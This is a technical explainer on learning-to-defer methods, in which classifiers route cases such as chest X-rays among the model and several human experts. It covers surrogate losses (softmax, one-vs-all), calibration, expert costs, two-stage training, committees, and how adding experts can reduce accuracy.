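# Deferral to several, unseen and changing human experts

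## Handing a case to a person: the setting and its assumptions

Learning to defer trains a machine-learning system to answer some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. It suits work where software is good on average but weak on some cases, and where a qualified person is available, such as reading scans, checking card payments for fraud or moderating posts. The system has to learn both how to answer and when to defer. The standard form of the method assumes one expert, or a short list of them, whose skill never changes and who have already answered every case in the training data. Few hospitals or fraud teams can meet these conditions, and researchers have begun to look for ways to replace them.

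For example, a radiology department might need to decide, for each chest X-ray, whether the patient has pneumonia. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same task as an example. The department has a *classifier*, a trained model that takes the image and returns an answer, and several doctors of differing skill. A *deferral rule*, which many papers call the rejector, uses the same image to select either the classifier or a particular doctor to answer. An *expert* is anyone the rule can pass a case to, and experts can be wrong.

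Training needs two separate records for each image. The *true label* is the answer that counts as correct, which may itself come from people, and the *expert answer* is what one particular doctor said. Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the true label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert answer from a single radiologist who had no part in it. If the doctor under study had voted on the true label, the data would overstate her accuracy, since she would be partly marking her own work. This separation is harder to achieve in practice. In the chest X-ray data of their own benchmark, the expert answer is picked at random from the several annotations for each image, and the consensus serves as the true label. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, keeps the two apart on two of its data sets by using the first three annotators as the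 experts and the rest to supply the reference outline.

### The error and the best rule

Older systems with an option to abstain applied the same penalty to every case they handed over. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with one based on the expert's own errors and called the result learning to defer. They give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on unpigmented tumours. A system with a fixed penalty hands those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and the patient would be better off with the machine's uncertain guess. Madras and colleagues also proved that the two approaches coincide when the expert's loss is the same on every case, so any advantage of learning to defer must come from experts being better at some cases than at others.

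Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then put the problem in the form that much of the later work uses. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the true label, $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $m$ for the expert's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 when the rule defers and 0 when it does not. The quantity to minimise is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{I}[r(x)=0]\;\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;\mathbb{I}[r(x)=1]\;\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\,\Big]$$

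where $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases. The classifier's mistakes count on the images it keeps, the doctor's on the images she receives. $L$ is therefore the share of all cases that the department gets wrong, whoever answered. Training methods cannot easily minimise a count of errors, which moves in jumps, so engineers use a smooth substitute, a surrogate loss.

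The best rule follows from taking one image at a time. If the classifier keeps the image, the chance of a mistake is one minus the probability of the likeliest label. If the doctor takes it, the chance is one minus the probability that she is right on an image like this. The smaller of the two should win, so the system should defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{k}\,P(y=k\mid x)$$

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended this to $J$ experts by letting $r(x)$ take any value from 0 (the classifier answers) to $J$ (the last expert on the list answers):

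$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{I}[r(x)=0]\;\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{I}[r(x)=j]\;\mathbb{I}[m_j\neq y]\,\Big]$$

The best rule now gives each case to the classifier or expert most likely to be right on it. The classifier keeps a case only if it is more likely to be right than every expert. If it ties with the best expert, that expert gets the case.

Suppose an X-ray arrives and the figures are these:

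| | Right on all X-rays | Right on X-rays like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | (not needed) | 70% |
| Doctor A | 80% | 60% |
| Doctor B | 65% | 90% |

If A is the only doctor on duty, the classifier should answer, because it gets 70% of such films right and A gets 60%. A department that went by overall records would send the film to A, and on a hundred such films it would make 40 mistakes instead of 30. If B is on duty, with or without A, the film should go to her despite her poor overall record, because only accuracy on this kind of film matters. The department would then make 10 mistakes per hundred.

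The classifier must be right on about seventy of every hundred films it scores at 70%. The rule also has to act before anyone has asked the doctor, using only the image. B may have information the software lacks, such as the patient's history, so her 90% is an average over that information.

The decision so far doesn't account for B's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an extra penalty on each deferral, which can change the outcome. If the department considers one reading by B as bad as a quarter of a mistake, her 90% counts as 65%, and the film stays with the classifier.

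The formula for the best deferral rule assumes the classifier is as accurate as the image allows. Real models have limited capacity and data, so training the classifier and the deferral rule together can work better than training them separately. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate cases with one straight line. The classifier fits neither group well when it is trained alone. If it is trained alongside an expert who is perfect on the larger group, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but it then does poorly on the larger group when the expert is away.

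### Four assumptions

The training data for the several-expert version is a table with one row per image, holding the image, the true label and every doctor's answer. A department that relies on such a table makes four assumptions:

- The experts on duty are the ones in the table.
- Each of them is as accurate now as when she gave those answers.
- Any of them can take any case at any time.
- Every one of them answered every training case.

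Suppose the department trained its system with A, but B is working tonight. The deferral rule still reflects A's record, so the classifier keeps the film described above, and the department gets 70% instead of the 90% B would have given it. If the department trained the system with B and A is working, the system defers to A and gets 60%, which is worse than not deferring at all. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, list ordinary ways for the doctor to change, such as a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital covering a shift or a new one joining the staff. A rule that chooses among several named doctors has one output for each, so a newcomer cannot receive any cases until somebody retrains the system.

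Accuracy can also change while the staff stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and perhaps recovers for a while after lunch. If B's accuracy on films like this one falls from 90% to 65% by late afternoon, the classifier becomes the better choice, but a rule that doesn't account for time will keep deferring to her.

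An expert's availability depends partly on workload, but the best rule decides each case separately, regardless of how many it has already sent to B. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of fraud detection, where people might review 5% of purchases. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, the standard method sends her every case that goes to a person. When her time is limited, she should instead get the cases where she makes the most difference. Suppose two films are waiting and B has time to read only one. On the film above, she would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 90%. On the other, the classifier and A each have a 50% chance of being right, and B has an 80% chance. B is more useful on the second film because she adds 30 percentage points there instead of 20, even though she is more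 accurate on the first.

Mozannar and colleagues can cap the total share of deferred cases, but this cap does not account for how many cases each doctor can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that methods for several experts generally neglect human capacity, and proposes assignments that respect it.

When the doctors are away, the classifier also has to classify the films it was trained to leave to them, and it has little skill on those films. Leitão and colleagues call this brittleness. They add that such a classifier is poorly suited to advising doctors, since its opinion is least reliable on the cases where a doctor would want one.

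Having every expert answer every case also takes a lot of work. For 10,000 films and three doctors, the department needs 30,000 readings, many of them on films that no sensible rule would send to a person. Leitão and colleagues note that if all $n$ members of a team review every deferred case, the team's capacity falls by a factor of $n$. In practice, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer*, a single expert or a small subset answers each case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey, adds that the answers should ideally come from the person who will later work with the system, which makes it hard to hire someone cheaper to provide them.

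The resulting gaps are not random. A department that already sends only doubtful films to its doctors has their answers on those films alone, and a model of B fitted to them may be wrong about how she reads the rest. A system in use also does not produce the data needed to retrain it, because the films that the classifier kept have no expert answer. Even the true label can be missing, as when a shop blocks a purchase and so never learns whether it was fraudulent.

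### How researchers test these systems

Few datasets record real decisions by named specialists on thousands of shared cases, so many experiments simulate the expert. Madras and colleagues did so, citing the difficulty of obtaining and evaluating real decision data. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert is always right on the first $k$ classes and guesses uniformly on the others. With $k=5$, it scores 55% overall, because it gets half the images right for certain and guesses one in ten of the rest correctly. Tailor and colleagues simulate groups of specialists similarly. On CIFAR-10, each specialist is always right on one class and has a set probability of knowing the answer on the others. The specialists differ sharply when this probability is 0.1 and are nearly interchangeable when it is 0.95.

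This design lets the experimenter know where each expert is strong and check whether the system has learned it. It also leaves the size of the benefit largely under the experimenter's control. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) acknowledges that the system rarely defers to weak experts and that near-perfect experts make the classifier redundant, and its experiments use strengths in between. Mozannar and Sontag deliberately limited their classifier to 90.47% accuracy, although the same type of network can reach 96.2%. Gains measured in such conditions show that a method works when there is room for improvement, but they are a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain.

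A common source of human answers is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected for a different purpose in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 crowd workers on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Each worker classified only 200 images, 2% of the set, so experimenters have to combine many people's answers to construct an expert who covers every image.

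Mozannar and Sontag sampled one answer per image from the recorded counts, which gave an "average annotator" who is right 95.22% of the time, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. The errors are real human errors, but they come from many people, and the annotator is hardly a specialist. Since CIFAR-10H covers only the test images, Mozannar and Sontag also had to predict the annotator's mistakes on the 50,000 training images, using a model fitted to 5,000. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) pools the workers into three groups and adds noise so that each group is knowledgeable on only four classes. The three resulting "experts" have accuracies of 43% to 45%, and most of their errors come from the added noise.

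ImageNet-16H is a harder test. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) created it for *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* by distorting 1,200 photographs in 16 classes at four levels of noise. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, each with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, people outperform the machines at the lowest noise level, and most of the machines outperform people at the highest. The dataset's drawback is its small size. Mozannar and colleagues treat each noise level as a separate task, with 1,200 images for training and testing combined.

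The usual measures are *system accuracy*, the share of all cases answered correctly by whoever answered; *coverage*, the share of cases the classifier keeps; and accuracy on deferred cases, the share of those cases the experts answered correctly. The last is easy to misread. On CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag's best variant reached a system accuracy of 96.29% at a coverage of 51.67%, and the classifier was right on 99.2% of the images it kept. These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of the deferred images, compared with 95.22% of all images. The annotator's accuracy was lower on the deferred images because the classifier had kept the easy ones.

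The person alone would have reached 95.22% accuracy, so the system gained about one point while consulting the person on half the images. A rival method, which modelled the classifier's and the person's confidence separately and compared them, reached 95.09%, no better than the person alone. But its classifier handled 79.48% of the images, so a department with very little human time might still prefer it. Mozannar and colleagues show this trade-off by varying the threshold for deferral and plotting accuracy against coverage.

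Simulated experts are simpler than real ones. A simulated expert has the same chance of being right on every image in a class, so a blurred cat is as easy for it as a sharp one. It usually has no patient's notes to draw on, and it does not tire unless someone programs it to. Researchers also tend to assign each simulated expert's strengths separately, while real people find many of the same images hard. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people's underlying scores for an image, against about 0.4 between a person and a machine. Two doctors with the same training will probably misread many of the same images, so the second adds less than a simulation would suggest.

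*FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection data set built for this field, treats collecting real expert answers on large data sets as unfeasible for now and argues for more realistic simulated answers. Some evidence suggests that simulation is good enough for certain questions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) repeated its tests with real CIFAR-10H annotators and found the same training failures as with simulated experts. But stored human answers do not capture the hand-over itself. The CIFAR-10H workers were sorting pictures as quickly and accurately as they could, not reviewing cases that a machine had passed to them. *DeferredSeg* likewise acknowledges that its clinicians' annotations stand in for corrections that a doctor would make only after the system had deferred.

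## Training a system to choose among several known experts

A department with the full table of films, true labels and doctors' answers would like to fit the classifier and the deferral rule so that the system makes as few errors as possible. But neural networks learn in small steps, each of which moves the network's internal weights in the direction that lowers the training objective. A count of errors gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the weights almost never alters who answers a film or what the answer is. The count stays flat except at the rare points where something does change, and there it jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call direct minimisation intractable for most kinds of model for this reason. Engineers therefore train on a substitute objective, called a surrogate loss, and the choice of surrogate affects both how accurate the system is and how many cases it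 hands over.

### Experts as extra classes

Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral to a single expert as an extra class, and Verma and colleagues extended the idea to several experts. With $K$ classes and $J$ experts, the network produces $K+J$ scores for each case, so three diagnoses and two doctors give five scores. If the highest score belongs to a class, the classifier predicts that class, and otherwise the case goes to the expert with the highest score.

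The softmax version of the loss first turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If $g_i$ is the score of option $i$, its share is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K+J}e^{g_r}}$$

and the loss on one case is

$$\Phi=-\log q_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{I}[m_j=y]\,\log q_{K+j}$$

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the share of the true label $y$ rises. The sum adds a similar term for each expert whose answer $m_j$ was right on this case. An expert who was wrong has no term, but her share still tends to shrink, because the shares add up to one and training raises those of the true label and the experts who were right.

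Suppose a film shows pneumonia, doctor A called it normal and doctor B called it pneumonia. Partway through training, the network gives the scores in the second column:

| Option | Score | Softmax share | Softmax loss | One-vs-all loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.164 | | 1.313 |
| Pneumonia (true) | 2 | 0.447 | 0.806 | 0.127 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.060 | | 0.693 |
| Doctor A (wrong) | 1 | 0.164 | | 1.313 |
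| Doctor B (right) | 1 | 0.164 | 1.806 | 0.313 |
| Total | | | 2.61 | 3.76 |

Pneumonia has the top score, so the classifier would answer, and it would be right, but the loss can still fall. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* gives a formula for the slope of the loss with respect to each score. Here the slope is twice the option's share, minus one if the option is correct. That gives −0.67 for doctor B, −0.11 for pneumonia, and positive values for the other three. The next training step moves each score against its slope, so B's score rises most, even though she wasn't needed on this film, because the loss ties her score to how often she is right on similar films.

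The one-vs-all version asks a separate yes-or-no question for each of the $K+J$ options: is this pneumonia, will doctor B be right, and so on. With $\phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is small when $z$ is large, the loss is

$$\psi=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{y'\neq y}\phi(-g_{y'})+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\phi(g_{K+j})+\sum_{j:\,m_j\neq y}\phi(-g_{K+j})$$

Training raises the scores of the true label and of the experts who were right, and lowers the rest. Doctor A now has her own term, 1.313, which directly lowers her score. The two totals in the table, 3.76 and 2.61, are on different scales, so the higher one is not a worse result. Under one-vs-all, B's score depends only on B's record, whereas under softmax all five options share a total probability of 1.

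### Reading a score as a chance of being right

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the expert is right. For example, B should be right on about 70% of the films where the system gives her a 70% chance of being right. The basic deferral rule uses only the order of the scores, but calibration matters when a department wants to check what the system has learned about its doctors, weigh a doctor's accuracy against her fee, or decide how many doctors to ask.

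With one-vs-all, the estimate comes straight from the score, as $1/(1+e^{-g})$. This always lies between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 means 73%. Softmax needs a detour. Write $p_j$ for expert $j$'s true chance of being right on a case. Verma and colleagues show that, after perfect training, her share is

$$q_{K+j}=\frac{p_j}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_i}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_j=\frac{q_{K+j}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{J}q_{K+i}}$$

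On the film from the previous section, the classifier is right 70% of the time, A 60% and B 90%. The denominator is $1+0.6+0.9=2.5$, so the shares are 0.28 for the most likely diagnosis, 0.24 for A and 0.36 for B. The second formula recovers B's chance of being right as $0.36/(1-0.60)=0.9$. If the network is slightly off and gives A a share of 0.34, taking the extra 0.10 from the diagnoses, this error about A raises B's estimated chance to $0.36/0.30$, or 120%, which is not a possible probability, even though B's own share has not changed.

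Verma and colleagues tested both effects in 2023 on CIFAR-10, capping any estimate above 100%. In one simulation, the system had between 4 and 20 copies of an expert who was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. Estimated accuracy differed from actual accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average for one-vs-all and 4.5 for softmax. In another simulation, one expert always guessed while three others improved from 20% to 95% on the first five classes. Softmax overestimated the guesser's accuracy, and its error grew almost in step with the others' skill, while one-vs-all estimated her accuracy correctly throughout.

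One-vs-all has its own weakness, which is that the classifier's estimates can contradict each other. In the worked case, it estimates 73% for normal, 88% for pneumonia and 50% for tumour, although only one can be true. Perfect training would remove the contradiction, but in a real network the classifier's top estimate may be too high or too low to compare fairly with a doctor's. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* avoids this by using softmax for the classes alone and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert.

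Better calibration also does not guarantee better decisions. In the test with copied experts, one-vs-all was more accurate with up to 12 experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20, even though it was still worse calibrated.

The same paper's main accuracy tests involved classifying skin lesions, galaxy shapes and hate speech. Verma and colleagues started with two experts and added better ones until there were ten. The skin lesion data set had no individual doctors' answers, so they simulated dermatologists, guided by a published accuracy range of 75% to 84% for diagnosis with a dermatoscope. The last simulated dermatologist added was right 80% of the time on its specialities. One-vs-all was never less accurate than a classifier working alone. Softmax was less accurate than the classifier on the skin and galaxy tasks, even though good experts were available, and the methods performed about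 the same on hate speech. These tests used 2023 networks and mostly simulated experts, and later work has looked more closely at how extra experts can lower accuracy.

### What the guarantees cover

Both losses are *consistent*, meaning that if training minimised them perfectly, the result would be the best possible deferral rule. With softmax, this is because perfect training divides every option's chance of being right by the same number, 2.5 in the example above, so the option with the largest share is also the one most likely to be right. Verma and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which mixed the outputs of the classifier and the experts, is not consistent.

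Consistency assumes that the model can represent any rule, but a real department's network has a fixed size and may be unable to represent the best one. Researchers have proposed two further guarantees for a limited family of models, called $\mathcal{H}$.

The first is a bound on the system's error. If training brings the surrogate loss close to the lowest value the model family can reach, the system's error must be close to the family's lowest error, with a correction for what the family cannot fit. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved such bounds in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* for a broad group of losses that includes the softmax loss.

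The second guarantee, *realizable consistency*, applies when some rule in the family makes no errors. Minimising the surrogate within that family should then find an error-free rule. According to Mao and colleagues (2025), none of the earlier joint losses for several experts had this property.

In the worked film, predicting pneumonia and deferring to doctor B are both correct, so a system that chose either with complete certainty would be perfect. But the softmax loss has a term for each, and it is lowest, at $2\log 2\approx 1.39$, when each gets half of the total. As the system becomes more certain of one, the other's share approaches zero and the loss grows without limit. If the family can express its perfect rule only with very unequal scores, training may settle on a different rule that makes mistakes.

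The 2025 loss removes this penalty. In its simplest form, with no charge for asking an expert, it reduces to

$$L=1-q_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}q_{K+j}$$

which is the share given to wrong options. On the worked film it is $1-0.447-0.164=0.39$. It reaches zero when all of the share is on correct options, however they divide it. Mao and colleagues proved that this loss is consistent in the ordinary sense, has the realizable property and comes with a bound. The bound's multiplier is $K+J$. With five options and no correction term, a loss within 0.01 of its minimum means an error rate within 5 percentage points of the best.

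To test the realizable property, they built a synthetic data set on which a linear rule could make no errors. Their loss came close to 100% accuracy, and the older losses did not. They also ran an ordinary comparison on four image sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and Tiny ImageNet. There were two simulated experts, one perfect on the first 30% of classes and the other on the next 30%. Each cell below gives system accuracy, then coverage:

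| Data set | Verma and colleagues | Mao and colleagues, 2023 loss | Mao and colleagues, 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9%, 63% | 92.0%, 67% | 92.2%, 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1%, 40% | 64.9%, 49% | 65.4%, 34% |
| SVHN | 95.9%, 65% | 95.8%, 79% | 96.1%, 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6%, 47% | 50.9%, 46% | 51.1%, 22% |

Mao and colleagues claim only that their loss matches the older ones. The share of cases sent to experts matters more to anyone paying for them. On SVHN, the new loss gained 0.3 points over the 2023 loss, but it sent 73% of cases to an expert instead of 21%. In a hospital, that gain would not justify the extra expert work.

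The new loss can also be hard to minimize, and a guarantee about its minimum is of limited use if training does not get near it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* calculates that the total gradient raising the scores of the correct options is never more than a quarter. It shrinks to nothing when the network gives those options little weight, which is when the network most needs correcting. On a forest-cover task with five trained models as experts, the system ended up deferring every case. The system's scores also do not provide an estimate of each expert's chance of being right.

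### Charging for an expert's time

The losses above treat an expert's answer as free, so a system has no reason to keep a film that both it and a doctor would get right. Mao and colleagues deal with this in their 2023 paper by giving each expert a cost on each case, for example

$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\mathbb{I}[m_j\neq y]+\beta_j$$

Here $\beta_j$ is a fee for asking expert $j$ at all, and $\alpha_j$ is the extra cost if she is wrong. The softmax loss changes in one place. Each expert's term now has the weight $1-c_j$ in place of the indicator:

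$$\Phi_c=-\log q_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\log q_{K+j}$$

Costs have to stay between 0 and 1, or the weight could become negative. Suppose the department sets doctor B's fee at 0.25 and the extra cost of her mistakes at 0.75, so that a wrong answer from her costs 1 in total, the same as a wrong answer from the classifier. B was right about the pneumonia film, so the weight on her term drops from 1 to 0.75 and the loss falls from 2.61 to 2.16. With the smaller weight, training raises her score less strongly.

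Over many films, the system should now compare expected costs. For the film from the previous section, asking B has an expected cost of $0.9\times0.25+0.1\times1=0.325$ and using the classifier has an expected cost of 0.30, so the system uses the classifier. If the fee were 0.20 and a wrong answer still cost 1, asking B would have an expected cost of 0.28, and the system would send her the film.

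The fee can differ between doctors, which helps when a consultant's time is worth more than a trainee's. If the expert scores are well calibrated, the department could instead account for the fee when comparing the estimates, without changing the training. This is easier with one-vs-all and lets the fee change from week to week. Either way, a fee does not limit how many films B receives in one afternoon.

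### Training together or in two stages

The methods described so far use *joint training*, in which the classifier and the deferral rule learn at the same time from one loss. In *two-stage training*, engineers first train the classifier in the ordinary way and freeze its parameters. They then train only the deferral rule, which assigns each case to either the classifier or one of the experts.

With a fixed classifier and one doctor, the second stage needs two scores, $r_1$ for the classifier and $r_2$ for the doctor. The 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues gives this loss for their costs $c_1$ and $c_2$:

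$$L=c_1\log\!\left(1+e^{\,r_1-r_2}\right)+c_2\log\!\left(1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}\right)$$

If cost simply means being wrong, only the first term remains for a film that the classifier gets wrong and the doctor gets right, so training raises the doctor's score above the classifier's. A film that both get right contributes nothing. If both are wrong, both terms remain and pull the scores towards each other.

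Joint training lets a limited classifier leave some cases to the experts, as in Mozannar and Sontag's toy example. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) tests this on 1,000 generated points in three clusters. A straight line could separate the labels in the first cluster. The labels in the other two were random, and each of two experts knew the answers in one of them. A linear classifier trained on all the points was right about 67% of the time. Joint training reached 100%, because the classifier learned the first cluster and left the others to the experts. Two methods for assigning crowd workers, which treated a classifier trained beforehand as another worker, reached 67% and about 83%. The example was built to favour joint training, and a larger network would have less need to give up accuracy on some cases to get others right.

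Joint training can also go wrong early, when the classifier's predictions are still almost random and the deferral rule learns to avoid it. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving the classifier a head start, but warn that if this lasts too long, the classifier is fitted to all inputs and loses the benefit of specialising.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes the two-stage setting as crucial for many applications. The obvious example is a large language model, which is too expensive to retrain whenever the set of experts changes. The guarantees for this setting are recent. An earlier two-stage loss had the realizable property only when costs were constant, which excludes costs based on whether an expert is right. The 2025 paper extends the property to those costs, but with three or more candidates the proof assumes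 that at most one of them is right on any case. That assumption will fail when the experts are competent doctors, because more than one of them will be right on most films.

The paper's experiment meets this condition. Mao and colleagues added a third expert that was always correct on the remaining 40% of classes, so exactly one expert was right on every image. The new loss raised accuracy from 92.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.0% to 68.7% on CIFAR-100, with gains of 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points on the other two datasets. These results don't show whether two-stage training beats joint training, because the joint-training tests used only two experts.

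Joint training makes most sense when the classifier is small, the team is stable and the doctors will always be there to take the cases it handles poorly. A hospital that has already bought its classifier, or needs one that can also work without doctors at night, is better off with two-stage training. It can then change the fees or the list of doctors and retrain only the deferral rule. The losses above assume that every doctor has given an answer for every training film, though the joint method of Keswani and colleagues can also train when some answers are missing.

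### Asking more than one expert

Keswani and colleagues let the system form a committee, whereas the methods so far send each case to a single person. For each case, their deferral rule weights every expert and the classifier, and the answer is a weighted vote. To save time, a department can cap the committee at $k$ members, whom the system draws at random in proportion to their weights.

Keswani and colleagues tested the committee method on real people, which was unusual in 2021. They paid 170 crowd workers to judge whether Twitter posts were offensive, and collected about ten answers for each of 1,471 posts. The workers averaged 77% accuracy, with individuals ranging from 38% to 98%. The classifier alone scored 78% and the committee method 85%, but a simple majority vote among the workers who had judged each post was right about 87% of the time, so the learned weights showed no advantage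 over counting votes. Committees with fewer than about 60 members did worse than the classifier alone. The system had difficulty telling good workers from bad ones, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to each worker having judged only 50 to 100 posts.

Verma and colleagues varied the number of experts consulted from case to case. They used conformal inference, which uses held-out cases to set a cut-off so that the chosen set leaves out the best expert no more than, say, 10% of the time. The experts in the set then vote. In a simulation with ten experts on CIFAR-10, this reached about 90% accuracy when only one or two experts knew the class. Always asking the top five stayed below 80% because the others outvoted the experts who knew. Once three experts knew the class, they had a majority among the five, and the two approaches did equally well. The first version chose far too many experts,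 since some were right by luck. A second version largely fixed this by filtering out experts with a low estimated chance of being right.

*Why Ask One When You Can Ask $k$?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces a Top-$k$ method that makes the number of experts consulted part of the deferral problem. The method ranks the classifier and the experts by how much accuracy they offer for their cost, and sends the case to the best $k$. Setting $k=1$ gives the ordinary deferral rule. The surrogate loss doesn't depend on $k$, so a department could train the system once and then ask three doctors on a quiet day and one on a busy day. The method works with joint and two-stage training, and its loss is consistent in both.

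A variant called Top-$k(x)$ also learns how many experts to ask on each case, depending on how hard the case is, how good the available experts are and what they charge. An easy film might go to one reader and a doubtful film to three. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) found that this achieved higher accuracy with less spending on consultations than asking a single expert or a fixed number of experts every time.

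## Why adding experts can lower accuracy, and how to prevent it

Systems trained with the softmax and one-vs-all losses can lose accuracy as experts are added, even when each new expert has a speciality that nobody else covers. The best rule would not have this problem. In a department that reads films, it would give each film to whoever is most likely to be right, so adding a doctor could not lower accuracy. If she were never the best choice, the rule would never pick her.

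*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. The study simulated "dog experts" that each specialised in five breeds, with no overlap between experts. An expert was right on 88% of photographs of its own breeds (85% in one caption) and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and it guessed on everything else. The classifier was MobileNet-v2, a small image network, and there was no penalty for asking an expert.

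As the number of experts grew from 4 to 20, the system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. Under softmax the classifier kept about 89% of the images throughout, so most of the extra errors must have been its own. Liu and colleagues plot the classifier's accuracy separately, and it falls steadily as experts are added. If all the deferred images were dogs, the classifier would have been right on roughly 54% of the images it kept with 4 experts and 48% with 20. One-vs-all also deferred too many images. With 20 experts it deferred 16% of them, although only 12% of the classes are dogs, so some images went to experts who could only guess.

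A classifier is *underfitting* when it learns its training data less well than it could. The training objective causes the underfitting here, since the images and the network stayed the same.

### How extra experts dilute the classifier's target

A perfectly trained softmax model gives each option a share equal to its chance of being right divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. This divisor grows as experts are added, because the loss adds a reward for each expert who was right, while the shares must still add up to one.

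Suppose the classifier's top diagnosis is right with probability 0.90 and every expert is right with probability 0.80. The classifier should keep the film, however many experts there are. The shares shrink as follows:

| Experts | Divisor | Top diagnosis | Each expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
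| 20 | 17.0 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

The order of the shares never changes, so a perfectly trained system would still choose correctly, but a real network gets its shares slightly wrong. If it overestimates an expert's share by 0.02, the classifier still has the largest share when there is one expert, but not when there are ten. The shares of the diagnoses also move closer together. If the second most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.10, the gap between its share and the top diagnosis's share falls from 0.444 with one expert to 0.089 with ten. Ten copies of the same doctor dilute the shares just as much as ten different doctors.

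The shrinking shares are only part of the explanation, because softmax depends on differences between scores, and the ideal difference between the diagnosis and an expert is $\log(0.90/0.80)$, about 0.12, however many experts there are. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* traces another part to the training steps, where the slope of the softmax loss contains a factor of one plus the number of experts who were right on that case. If six of eight doctors read a film correctly, the film counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary classifier training. Films that most doctors get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on those and neglects the doubtful ones, where the choice between classifier and doctor matters most.

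Earlier research had found underfitting with a single expert, but only when the system charged a fee for asking the expert. In the losses studied, the fee adds a term that spreads some of the reward over wrong labels, diluting the classifier's target. The existing remedies remove that term, but the dog-expert test had no fee and so no such term to remove. Its dilution came from the sum of the experts' accuracies, which is at most 1 with one expert but can approach 20 with twenty.

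### Rewarding one correct expert

If the department knew which doctor was best on each film, it could train the system against that doctor alone, and the divisor would never exceed 2. It doesn't know, but it can guess from the network's current scores. The loss could include only the expert with the highest score and reward deferral to her if she was right.

Liu and colleagues show that this makes the loss jump. On the pneumonia film from earlier, doctor A was wrong, doctor B was right, and both had a score of 1. If B's score is slightly higher than A's, the loss includes B's term and is 2.61. If A's score is slightly higher, the chosen expert was wrong, B's term disappears, and the loss drops to 0.81. The slope on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so training by small steps can't account for it. The loss is also lower when the doctor who was wrong ranks first.

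Their own method is called PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". It first discards everyone who was wrong on the film and then picks the highest score among the rest:

$$\Phi_{\text{PiCCE}}=-\log q_y-\log q_{K+j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_{j:\,m_j=y}\,g_{K+j}$$

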